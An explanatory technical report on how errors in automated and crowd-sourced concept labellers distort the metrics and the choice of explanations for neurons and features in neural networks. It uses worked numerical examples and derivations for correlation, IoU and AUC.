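# How Errors in Automated Concept Labellers Distort Explanations of Neurons and Features

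## How a neuron or feature gets its explanation

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, through layers of small computing units, each of which produces a number. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find out what makes a unit's number high or low. Their explanation of a unit is usually a short phrase, such as "dog", "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

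Researchers can write such phrases by hand for a few units, but GPT-2 XL, a small language model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the current practice for language models to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

Before anyone can say that a unit tracks dogs, a labeller has to decide which inputs contain dogs. The labeller may be a dataset's annotators, a crowd worker or a model, and its mistakes pass into the explanation. A wrong explanation can do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray model whose pneumonia predictions seem to rest on a neuron for lung opacity, when the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital.

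### Features, activations and concepts

In this report, a feature is any unit inside a network that has one value, called its activation, for each input. It can be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted sum of neurons), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity through a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers run the network on a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, and record the feature's activation on each one. An input can be a whole image, a single pixel or a single token (a word or piece of a word), depending on how detailed the analysis is.

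A concept must also be turned into numbers, since a phrase like "shiny blue feather" cannot be compared with a list of numbers. Yan and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes an input and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses a stricter version, in which the function returns only 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Applying either function to every input gives a second list, the same length as the first.

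That second list has two versions. The true label c records whether the concept is present in an input. The given label ĉ records the labeller's answer, and the calculation uses only ĉ.

### From candidate concepts to an explanation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set the pattern that most later methods follow. They took their candidate concepts from Broden, which merges five annotated image datasets covering objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures. A program added the colour labels, so Broden is not entirely human-labelled. For each feature, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of all image locations exceed, and counted those locations as active. They then measured how much the active region overlapped with the annotated region for every concept. The concept with the greatest overlap became the explanation, provided the overlap exceeded a rather low minimum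 of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In outline, the procedure has four steps. A list or a model supplies candidate concepts, a labeller marks the inputs for each candidate, a score compares the marks with the activations, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the explanation. If a is the list of activations and ĉₜ is the list of labels the labeller gives for candidate t, the explanation is the t with the highest score s(a, ĉₜ).

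The labels in the second step come from a handful of sources:

- Annotated datasets such as Broden hold labels that people made in advance, for a fixed list of concepts.
- Image–text models such as CLIP and SigLIP rate how well a phrase fits an image, which gives a label for any phrase one cares to type.
- Language models read a passage and judge whether it expresses the concept, or predict how active the feature will be on each token.
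- Crowd workers, whom researchers hire through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, look at inputs and answer whether the concept is there.

### The "pet" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six images to show how the score works: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three and inactive on the rest, so the right explanation is "pet". The paper compares "pet" with three other explanations.

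| Candidate | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | Score recall | Score precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(neuron active)* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Score recall is the share of active inputs that have the concept. "Dog" covers two of the three active images, hence 0.67. Score precision is the share of inputs with the concept that are active, so "animal", present in all six images and active in three, gets 0.5. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both. (Some papers treat the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. That swaps the names recall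 and precision, and it is worth checking which convention a paper follows.)

Recall alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU distinguishes "pet" from all three. The paper turns this observation into two tests, one with missing labels and one with extra labels, and IoU passes both. So does Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and can use graded activations without dividing them into active and inactive. On the six images, the correlation is 1 for "pet", about 0.71 for "dog" and about 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because that label is the same for every image.

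Suppose the labeller makes one mistake and fails to recognise the cat as a pet. The given labels for "pet" become 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the same as the row for "dog". The neuron has not changed, but the IoU of the correct explanation drops from 1 to 0.67, and the two candidates now get the same result on any score.

### Everything passes through two lists

The same thing can happen beyond this toy case. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier evaluation methods that look very different and wrote each as a function of two vectors, the activations and the concept labels. When researchers show people the images that most strongly activate a feature and ask whether a phrase fits them, they are measuring score recall with crowd labels. Network Dissection measures IoU with dataset labels. When a language model reads an explanation and predicts the feature's activations, its predictions serve as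 the labels, and the usual score is their correlation with the real activations.

Because the labels are one of only two ingredients, no later stage automatically removes labelling errors. A given score may still ignore some errors. The recall score, for example, depends only on the labels of active inputs, so a labeller could be wrong about every inactive input without changing it, whereas IoU and correlation use the labels of all inputs.

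A few evaluations fall outside the framework, which covers only the inputs that activate a feature. One kind compares an explanation's wording with a human-written reference description. Another examines how a feature affects the network's output.

### Proposing, marking, judging

Wrong decisions about concepts can enter at three points. The first is when the explainer, a model or procedure, writes a candidate description. It often works from the top-activating inputs alone, and these tend to share more than one property. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-18 whose top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When they tested the two descriptions, the activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses the problem before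 testing, by also giving the explainer images that resemble the top ones but activate the feature only weakly. A property that both groups share is then a poor candidate for the explanation.

A fixed list of candidates can also fail because it lacks the right phrase. Bau and colleagues conceded that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports a neuron that seemed to represent shops or shop windows but got a misaligned explanation because the concept set lacked them. The remedy was to add the missing concepts and run the search again. In *LINE* (2026), a language model keeps proposing new phrases after the initial list has run out. One neuron first labelled "pool table" turned out to respond more strongly to "weightlifting". In cases like these, every label may be correct, and better labelling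 of the same candidates would not help.

The missed cat is an error in marking which inputs contain the concept. The design of some methods causes similar misses. These methods generate pictures from the explanation with an image model, count those pictures as containing the concept, and count all ordinary comparison images as not containing it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the comparison images do contain it, so the labels are incomplete from the start.

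Finally, a scorer judges the finished explanation. The scorer may be a person or, for language-model features, usually another language model. Its answers are labels too, and they should depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common format in which the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The examples came from Neuronpedia, a public site for sparse-autoencoder features. Because the software had cropped the active passages around the point of strongest activation, the trivial rule "yes if the middle token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (0.5 is chance) without using the explanation. The language-model scorers reached 0.838.

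Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and the rule's figure drops to 0.880 if the marks in the inactive passages fall at random positions instead. The scorers also did not seem to exploit the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about the test material, because a high score on such items is weak evidence that the scorer understood the text.

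Scores also vary for reasons largely unrelated to a labeller's mistakes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the scorer fixed and varied other parts of the pipeline. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in one common score, and the design of the sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. So when two labellers get different scores for a feature, it matters whether they saw the same inputs.

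### Measuring a labeller's errors

The terms for labelling errors come mostly from medicine, where the "labeller" is a diagnostic test, but they apply equally to an email spam filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are spam, so the prevalence (π) of spam is 10%. If the filter catches 90 of the 100 spam messages, its sensitivity (Se), the share of actual positives it labels correctly, is 0.90. If it lets through 855 of the 900 genuine messages, its specificity (Sp), the share of actual negatives it labels correctly, is 0.95. The quantity J = Se + Sp − 1 measures how well the filter separates the two groups, and here it is 0.85. A filter that labelled messages by coin toss would have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and a J of 0.

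The spam folder now holds 135 messages, and 45 of them, a third, are genuine. In a week when only 10 of the 1,000 messages are spam, the same filter would catch 9 of them and divert about 50 genuine ones, so more than four-fifths of the folder would be genuine messages. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that sensitivity and specificity are considered fairly stable properties of a test, while the share of its positive results that are correct varies with prevalence.

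Most concepts are rare in a probing dataset, so even a labeller with a low error rate can often produce more false positives than true ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that Mechanical Turk workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If workers err equally often in both directions and 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a single worker would correctly mark 87 of those 100 and wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900.

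Error rates don't show where the errors fall, which also matters. In a study of whether smoking is linked to a disease, a badly worded question about smoking would confuse sick and healthy people alike. Epidemiologists call the resulting errors non-differential misclassification. But if sick people search their memories harder than healthy people do, the errors differ between the groups, and the misclassification is differential.

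For features, activation takes the place of illness. An error is activation-independent if, for a given true label, it is equally likely whatever the feature's activation. For example, a crowd worker who hits the wrong key on one image in twenty, whatever the image shows, makes activation-independent errors. An error is activation-dependent if, for the same true label, it is more common when the feature is active than when it is inactive, or the reverse.

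Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study a closely related problem, where image–text models supply the concept labels used to train a readable layer inside a classifier. They argue that random mistakes can cancel out but consistent ones do not, such as those of a labeller that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. If that labeller is used to explain a feature that responds to sky, its false "clouds" labels all fall on images of clear sky, where the feature is active. "Clouds" therefore gets the same score as "sky".

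In epidemiology, non-differential errors pull an estimated effect towards zero, with some exceptions, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. Differential errors can push the estimate either way, as *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains, so they can make a link look stronger than it is.

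### When the feature itself is mixed

An explanation can score poorly even when every label is correct, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a feature is active on 50 images of dogs and 50 of car windows, and a perfect labeller marks the dogs. The explanation "dog" gets a score recall of 0.5. A feature that is active on 100 images of dogs and nothing else gets the same score recall if its labeller misses half of them. If neither labeller marks any inactive image, the score precision (1) and the IoU (0.5) are also the same in both cases. The only way to tell the cases apart is to look at the 50 active images that the labeller did not mark.

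Mu and Andreas let explanations of a scene classifier's neurons combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged 31% of them polysemantic and found a meaningful combination in the other 69%. One neuron whose single best label was "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 with the longer description. They judged that another neuron detects vertical rails, a concept for which Broden has no annotations. Its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", so anyone going by the labels alone would have wrongly classed it as polysemantic.

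Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to distinguish bad descriptions from mixed features automatically. One check tests whether sentences that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does. A feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" failed this check because its description was just "belt". Another check, purity, measures whether strong activations occur only where the concept is present, and a low value can reveal a polysemantic feature even when the description captures its main concept. But purity depends on a language model's ratings of which passages express the concept. If the model misses the concept in strongly activating passages, purity falls just as it would if the feature responded to something else.

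## How labelling errors change an explanation's score

The crowd worker in the earlier example errs 13% of the time. In a set of 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show lizards (a prevalence of 1%), the worker marks 87 of the lizards and 1,287 pictures without one, so only 6.3% of the 1,374 positive labels are right. If a feature is active on every picture of a lizard and no others, "lizard" is a perfect explanation of it, and every common score would be at its maximum with true labels.

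With the worker's labels, score recall drops to 0.87, correlation to about 0.21, and both score precision and IoU to 0.063. The IoU is 0.063 because only 87 of the 1,387 pictures that are active or labelled are both. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), another common score, drops to 0.53. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled input has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half, so random labels would get 0.5.

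Nobody would guess from most of these numbers that the explanation was perfect, even though the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to how the feature activates. All the errors in the calculations below are activation-independent in this way.

### The formula for correlation

Correlation starts from covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When the concept is present, the labeller says "yes" with probability Se. When it is absent, the labeller says "yes" with probability 1 − Sp. The difference between these two probabilities is J, so one expression covers both cases:

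average of ĉ = (1 − Sp) + J · c

If the errors are activation-independent, this holds at every level of activation. Adding a constant to a quantity doesn't change its covariance with anything else, and multiplying it by J multiplies the covariance by J. Hence

cov(a, ĉ) = J · cov(a, c)

For the lizard labeller J is 0.74, so the covariance loses only about a quarter of its size. But correlation also divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the two lists. For a list of zeros and ones in which a share p are ones, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The true labels have a share π of ones. The given labels have a share q, made up of true and false positives:

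q = π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Putting the pieces together,

corr(a, ĉ) = corr(a, c) · J · √( π(1−π) / q(1−q) )

With π = 0.01 and q = 0.137, the square root is 0.29, and 0.74 × 0.29 is 0.21, so most of the loss comes from the square root. The labeller turns a list with 100 ones into a list with 1,374, and the extra variation is unrelated to the feature.

The formula also holds for imperfect features and non-binary activations. A feature whose true correlation with "lizard" is 0.5 would score about 0.11 with the same labeller. These scores are long-run averages, and the score in a finite dataset will vary around them.

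Score recall follows a simpler rule because it is an average of labels over the active inputs. The observed value is (1 − Sp) plus J times the true value, so errors can raise an explanation's score. For example, a feature that never fires on lizards has a true score recall of 0 for "lizard", but this labeller would give it 0.13.

### The formula for AUC

AUC compares pairs of inputs, so its formula depends on how often the given labels are right. Let u be the share of given positives that are right, and v the share of given negatives that are right. Draw one input from each group and ask how likely the given positive is to have the higher activation:

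- If both labels are right, which happens with probability uv, the answer is the true AUC.
- If both are wrong, with probability (1−u)(1−v), the pair is the wrong way round and the answer is 1 minus the true AUC.
- Otherwise both inputs have the concept or both lack it, and the answer is ½.

Adding up the cases gives

observed AUC − ½ = (u + v − 1) · (true AUC − ½)

In the lizard example, u is 0.063 and v is 0.998, so the factor is about 0.062. The perfect feature's score is therefore 0.031 away from chance instead of 0.5.

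Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved a more general version of this relation. The result helps with their goal of training classifiers on bad labels. The factor is the same for every classifier, so the one with the best AUC on the bad labels also has the best AUC on the true ones. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) had already shown that one can optimise AUC without knowing how the labels went wrong.

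Someone searching a network for the feature that best fits "lizard" scores every feature against the same labels, so errors of this kind shrink all the correlations in the same proportion and leave their order intact, apart from chance. But explaining a feature means comparing different concepts for that one feature. Each concept has its own prevalence and error rates, so the correlations can shrink by different proportions and change order.

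### Why rare concepts suffer most

Keeping the perfect feature and the 13% error rate but changing the prevalence gives the following scores:

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are right | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 6.3% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

As with the spam filter, true positives become fewer as the concept gets rarer, while false positives remain common. Once a concept is rare, the correlation is roughly proportional to the square root of its prevalence, so a concept a hundred times rarer gets about a tenth of the score. The bottom row is not an extreme case, since each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard photo collection for training and testing image classifiers, covers 0.1% of the images.

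When a concept is rare, false positives therefore lower the correlation far more than misses do. If the lizard labeller missed 13% of lizards but produced no false positives, the correlation would be 0.93. If it found every lizard but wrongly marked 13% of the other pictures, the correlation would be 0.25. To keep the correlation at 0.9, a labeller that misses nothing could produce only about 23 false positives among the 9,900 pictures without a lizard, which is a specificity of 99.8%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a labeller is good enough for a rare concept, because it counts misses and false positives equally.

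The same arithmetic applies in radiology. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 cases in which a language model reads radiology reports and its answers serve as the truth for judging a diagnostic model. When 10% of patients had the disease and the language model's specificity was 90%, a flawless diagnostic model appeared to detect only about 53% of the diseased patients. (The abstract attributes this figure to a specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%.) The figure is the observed sensitivity, the share of positively labelled cases that the diagnostic model flags, which corresponds to score precision for a feature. When 90% of patients had the disease, the pattern reversed and the distortion came from cases the language model missed.

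The simulations also covered an imperfect diagnostic model, with a true sensitivity of 95%. At 10% prevalence, once the specificity of the labels fell below 95%, the whole spread of results from 5,000 trials lay below the true value, so averaging more trials would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

In their Mechanical Turk study of neuron explanations, Oikarinen and colleagues gave the same warning about rare concepts, and their results are consistent with it. For neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50, the best explanation method had an average correlation of 0.24 with labels from the image–text model SigLIP and 0.18 with crowd labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest label noise as a possible reason that scores were generally lower with crowd labels. The comparison is imperfect because SigLIP also makes mistakes and the crowd figure already combines two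 ratings per image.

### Deleting and adding labels on purpose

Choosing a metric that labelling errors seem to hardly affect, such as score recall, which kept 0.87 in the lizard example, doesn't solve the problem. Two tests from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* show why, although Oikarinen and colleagues designed them to expose metrics that fail to distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too narrow or too broad.

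The missing-labels test starts with a concept that fits a feature and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half. The remaining labels resemble those of a narrower concept, such as "black cat" for a feature that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled. The result resembles a broader concept, such as "animal" for a feature that responds only to dogs. Both tests make the labels fit the feature worse, so the score should fall. Because metrics have different ranges, Oikarinen and colleagues first rescaled them all to 0–1. A metric passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of features in both tests.

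They ran the tests on eight groups of real features from image classifiers and two sizes of the language model GPT-2, using dataset labels as the truth. They also simulated features that match a concept exactly, at prevalences from about 50% down to 0.01%. Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1-score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

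Some of the five metrics are closely related. F1-score always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, so it is sensitive to a constant shift in the activations. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier's concept layer made cosine similarity almost useless for identifying the right explanations.

Deleting labels at random is also only a rough approximation of a narrower concept. To check the approximation, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, and got nearly the same results.

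The altered labels could also have come from a careless labeller. One who misses half of all lizards but raises no false alarms (sensitivity 0.5, specificity 1) produces the labels of the missing-labels test. One who finds every lizard but also marks 100 other pictures (specificity about 0.99) produces those of the extra-labels test. The labels to change are chosen at random, so the errors are activation-independent and the correlation formula should predict the outcome. It predicts that the correlation falls from 1 to 0.705 for missing labels and to 0.703 for extra ones. In the simulation at 1% prevalence, the scores fell by 0.147 and 0.148 on the rescaled metric, where a correlation of −1 becomes 0. Doubling these falls converts them to the usual scale, where they match the formula's predictions.

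The scores below are for the perfect lizard feature under each kind of labeller. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the activation agree.

| Metric | Half the positives missing | Positives doubled | 13% errors both ways | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.87 | no |
| Score precision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | no |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.87 | no |
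| AUC | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.53 | no |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | yes |
| F1-score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.12 | yes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.21 | yes |

Accuracy barely moves in either test because most pictures are neither active nor labelled, and its small drops vanish as the concept gets rarer. The same happens to AUC when labels are missing. (Oikarinen and colleagues list this version as "inverse AUC". Their plain "AUC" swaps the roles of labels and activations. It would be 0.87 with the 13% labeller, and it fails the extra-labels test instead.)

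No choice of metric removes the problem of labelling errors, because a metric is computed from only two lists. A list missing half its positives looks the same whether the phrase was too narrow or the labeller missed half the cases. Any metric that lowers the score for a narrow phrase must therefore also lower it for the labeller's misses. The same applies to broad phrases and false positives. Score recall holds up well against false positives because it cannot separate "pet" from "animal".

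Evaluations with generated pictures start with incomplete labels, and most of them use metrics that fail the missing-labels test, such as the difference in average activation between inputs with and without the label. Oikarinen and colleagues call this failure desirable for such labels, because the gaps do not affect the score, but they warn against relying on these metrics alone. They also tried combining metrics, and the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC passes both tests, so it responds to both kinds of labelling error.

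The choice of inputs can also hide labelling errors. To save money, many evaluations of language-model features draw half their sample from the most active inputs and half at random. In such a sample, about half the pictures would show a lizard, and the 13% labeller would give the perfect feature a correlation of about 0.74 instead of 0.21. The score rises only because the sample has far fewer lizard-free pictures that the labeller could wrongly mark as showing a lizard. Correlation measured this way also fails the extra-labels test, because the sample contains too few inputs where an overly broad concept applies but the feature is inactive.

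It still seems wiser to use a metric that is sensitive to labelling errors, and then check how good the labels are, than to switch to an insensitive one. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored right and wrong explanations for neurons whose function they knew, mostly output neurons that stand for a class or a word. Correlation was best at separating the right explanations from the wrong ones, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.67 for score recall.

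### An active input without the label

The same ambiguity arises for individual inputs, as it did for the feature that was active on dogs and car windows. An active picture without the label is either a missed case or an instance of off-target firing, in which the feature responds to something else. The number of such pictures is a sum of both:

active but unlabelled = (1 − Se) · (active with the concept) + Sp · (active without it)

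Suppose the 13% labeller leaves 30 of a feature's 100 active pictures unlabelled. We would expect this if the feature is active on 77 pictures of lizards and 23 of other things, in which case about 10 of the 30 are missed lizards and 20 are off-target. Working out this split requires the labeller's error rates, which we can't determine from the activations and labels alone. Pictures with a label but no activation are also ambiguous, since they may be false alarms or a sign that the explanation is too broad. In the original example, all 1,287 such pictures were false alarms.

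Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, made an early attempt to measure off-target firing. They worked with a scene classifier whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons, which an automatic method had already explained using about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They searched Google Images for each explanation and measured how often the neuron was active on the resulting pictures. They also measured how often it was active on pictures without the concept, which is the explanation's error margin. They calculated this margin for activations above zero and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum.

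Off-target firing was common. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a road, was active on 96% of pictures of central reservations and on 85% of other pictures. Raising the threshold from two-fifths to three-fifths of the maximum cut the error margin from 20% to 3%. Requiring several neurons to be active together also helped. One "skyscraper" neuron was active on 55% of pictures without a skyscraper, but four such neurons were active together on only 13%. However, the four detected only 81% of skyscrapers, compared with 99% for the single neuron.

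Dalal and colleagues then checked the margins on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with detailed object annotations. They found the annotations "still too incomplete" and paid crowd workers to add missing concepts to 1,050 images. Without these additions, a "building" neuron's response to an unannotated building would have counted as off-target firing.

The hypothesis was that margins on ADE20K would be no higher than those from Google Images. Of 33 explanations, 13 had a significantly lower margin on ADE20K at the lowest threshold and 23 at the highest. Some others had a higher margin on ADE20K. The "buffet" neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 12% of Google's buffet-free pictures but on 26% of ADE20K's. "Central reservation" counts as confirmed at the highest threshold, although its margin rose from 2.9% on Google Images to 3.8% on ADE20K.

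For a pair of "building" neurons, the margin for any activation fell from 43% to 11%. Better labels could explain part of the drop if Google's pictures for other phrases also showed buildings. But the two collections also contain different kinds of pictures, and the study cannot separate the two causes. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), also from Kansas State University, still reports both activation shares for each neuron.

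The error margin is also easy to misread. For "buffet", it measures the share of buffet-free pictures on which the neuron exceeds its threshold. Dalal and colleagues instead take the 12% to mean that when the neuron exceeds the threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. The lizard calculation applies here too, with the neuron in place of the labeller. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet, a margin of 12.4% implies about 1,225 detections without a buffet and at most 100 with one, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

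## How labelling errors lead to the wrong concept

A feature's explanation is the candidate concept with the highest score. Labelling errors that lower every score equally leave the explanation unchanged, but errors that affect some scores more than others can put the wrong concept first. This can happen when the labeller recognises one concept better than another. It can also happen when the labeller's mistakes correlate with the feature's activation, so that the labeller applies a wrong concept to the inputs where the feature is active.

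### Easy concepts can beat hard ones

Suppose a feature is active only on the 100 pictures of lizards in a set of 10,000, and the labeller is wrong about whether a picture shows a lizard 13% of the time. "Lizard" then has a correlation of 0.21 with the feature instead of 1. Suppose also that 50 of the lizards are sitting on rocks, another 350 pictures show a rock without a lizard, and the labeller makes no mistakes about rocks. "Rock" is a poor explanation, since the feature is inactive on most pictures of rocks, but its correlation is 0.24, so it ranks above "lizard". It also ranks higher by IoU, at 0.11 compared with 0.06.

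The errors in this example are activation-independent, so the earlier formula for correlation applies. It multiplies the true correlation by 0.21 for "lizard" and by 1 for "rock". Any perfectly labelled concept with a true correlation above 0.21 would therefore have scored higher than "lizard", the right answer. If the worker were wrong about lizards 11% of the time instead of 13%, "lizard" would score 0.241 and "rock" 0.236.

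Some concepts are harder for models to learn than others. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) finds that the concepts in a probing dataset are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, and recommends using only easily learnable concepts. This restriction should make a labeller's error rates more even across concepts, but it also excludes the correct label if that label is hard to learn.

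Oikarinen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that imperfect labels disturb the ranking. Their test uses neurons with known functions and ranks all neuron-phrase pairs in a single list. A score of 1 means every correct pair ranked above every incorrect one. They ran the test on two image classifiers, once with the dataset's own labels and once with labels from SigLIP, using the same neurons and images both times.

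| Neurons and candidates | Correlation, dataset labels | Correlation, SigLIP labels | IoU, dataset labels | IoU, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The same plus 400 broader categories | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 365 types of scene (Places365) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

SigLIP's labels did little damage when the candidates were the 1,000 classes, but much more when broader categories were added. One likely reason is that the list then includes phrases similar to the right one, so a small difference in labelling can change which phrase is chosen. SigLIP may also be worse at judging broad categories, and the comparison can't separate these two causes. The figures also don't show what share of neurons would get a wrong explanation, because a right pair can also be outranked by a wrong pair from a different neuron.

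The best metric changed with the labels. In all three rows, correlation did better than the area under the precision–recall curve with dataset labels and worse with SigLIP's. A metric chosen because it works well on clean labels may not be the best one for the labels actually used.

### When the errors follow the activation

The formula for covariance in the previous section assumed activation-independent errors. Without that assumption it gains a second term.

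Split the inputs into those that have the concept and those that lack it. The covariance of any two quantities is then the sum of a part that comes from the difference between the two groups and a part that comes from variation within them. Let D be the difference in average activation between the groups. For the true labels, which don't vary within a group, only the first part exists:

cov(a, c) = π(1−π) · D

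The given labels also differ between the groups, but their averages differ by J instead of 1, so the between-group part is J times as large. The within-group part is the covariance of activations and given labels inside each group, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size. Together,

cov(a, ĉ) = J · cov(a, c) + E[cov(a, ĉ | c)]

where

E[cov(a, ĉ | c)] = π · cov(a, ĉ | concept present) + (1−π) · cov(a, ĉ | concept absent)

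The true label is the same throughout each group, so the given label can vary with activation there only if the labeller's errors do. If the errors don't depend on activation, the second term is zero and the earlier formula holds. If the labeller marks the concept more readily where the feature is active, the term is positive. It can be large even when cov(a, c) is zero, so a concept with no relation to the feature can still score well. The term can also be negative, for example when the labeller tends to miss the concept on active inputs, and then a good explanation scores too low.

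For a rare concept, the weight 1−π is close to 1, so nearly all of the second term comes from false positives.

### Ducks and water

This constructed example uses numbers chosen to make the effect easy to see. Of 10,000 images, 1,000 show water, and the feature is active on exactly those, so "water" is a perfect explanation. Ducks appear in 100 images, 90 of them on water. The labeller finds every duck, but because it has learned to associate ducks with water, it also marks "duck" on 60% of the 910 water images that have no duck. It marks "water" on only half of the water images. It makes no other mistakes.

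| Candidate and labels | Labelled | Active and labelled | Active, labelled or both | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water, true labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| duck, true labels | 100 | 90 | 1,010 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| water, given labels | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| duck, given labels | 646 | 636 | 1,010 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

"Duck" scores best on both metrics. In the covariance formula for "duck", the first term is 0.0076 and the second is 0.0496, so almost seven-eighths of the covariance comes from the 546 false labels.

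The labeller's error rates give little indication that it will lead to the wrong concept. It is right about ducks in 94.5% of images and about water in 95%, and its sensitivity and specificity for ducks are 1 and 0.945. The wrong concept results from which images get the false labels. If the same 546 false labels fell at random on images without ducks, only about 50 would land on active images, and the IoU of "duck" would be 0.093.

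Even that is slightly above the true value of 0.089. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that random false positives raise IoU only when, among inputs without the concept, the ratio of active to inactive ones exceeds the current IoU. Here the ratio is 910 to 8,990, or 0.101. So random false positives can slightly raise the IoU of a bad explanation while lowering that of a good one, but they don't come close to giving "duck" the highest IoU.

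The example also depends on the labeller missing some of the water. If it found all the water, "water" would have an IoU of 1 and "duck" could not score higher, however many false "duck" labels there were. With the false labels in the example, "duck" scores higher than "water" when the labeller finds less than 63% of the water.

CLIP can detect a concept in an image that doesn't show it. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) found that, within a class that usually has a concept, CLIP scores images almost the same for that concept whether or not it is visible. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), the top concept that a CLIP-based classifier detected in one misclassified scene was "canoeing", although nobody in the picture was canoeing. The paper suggests that this happened because pictures of canoeing usually show lakes.

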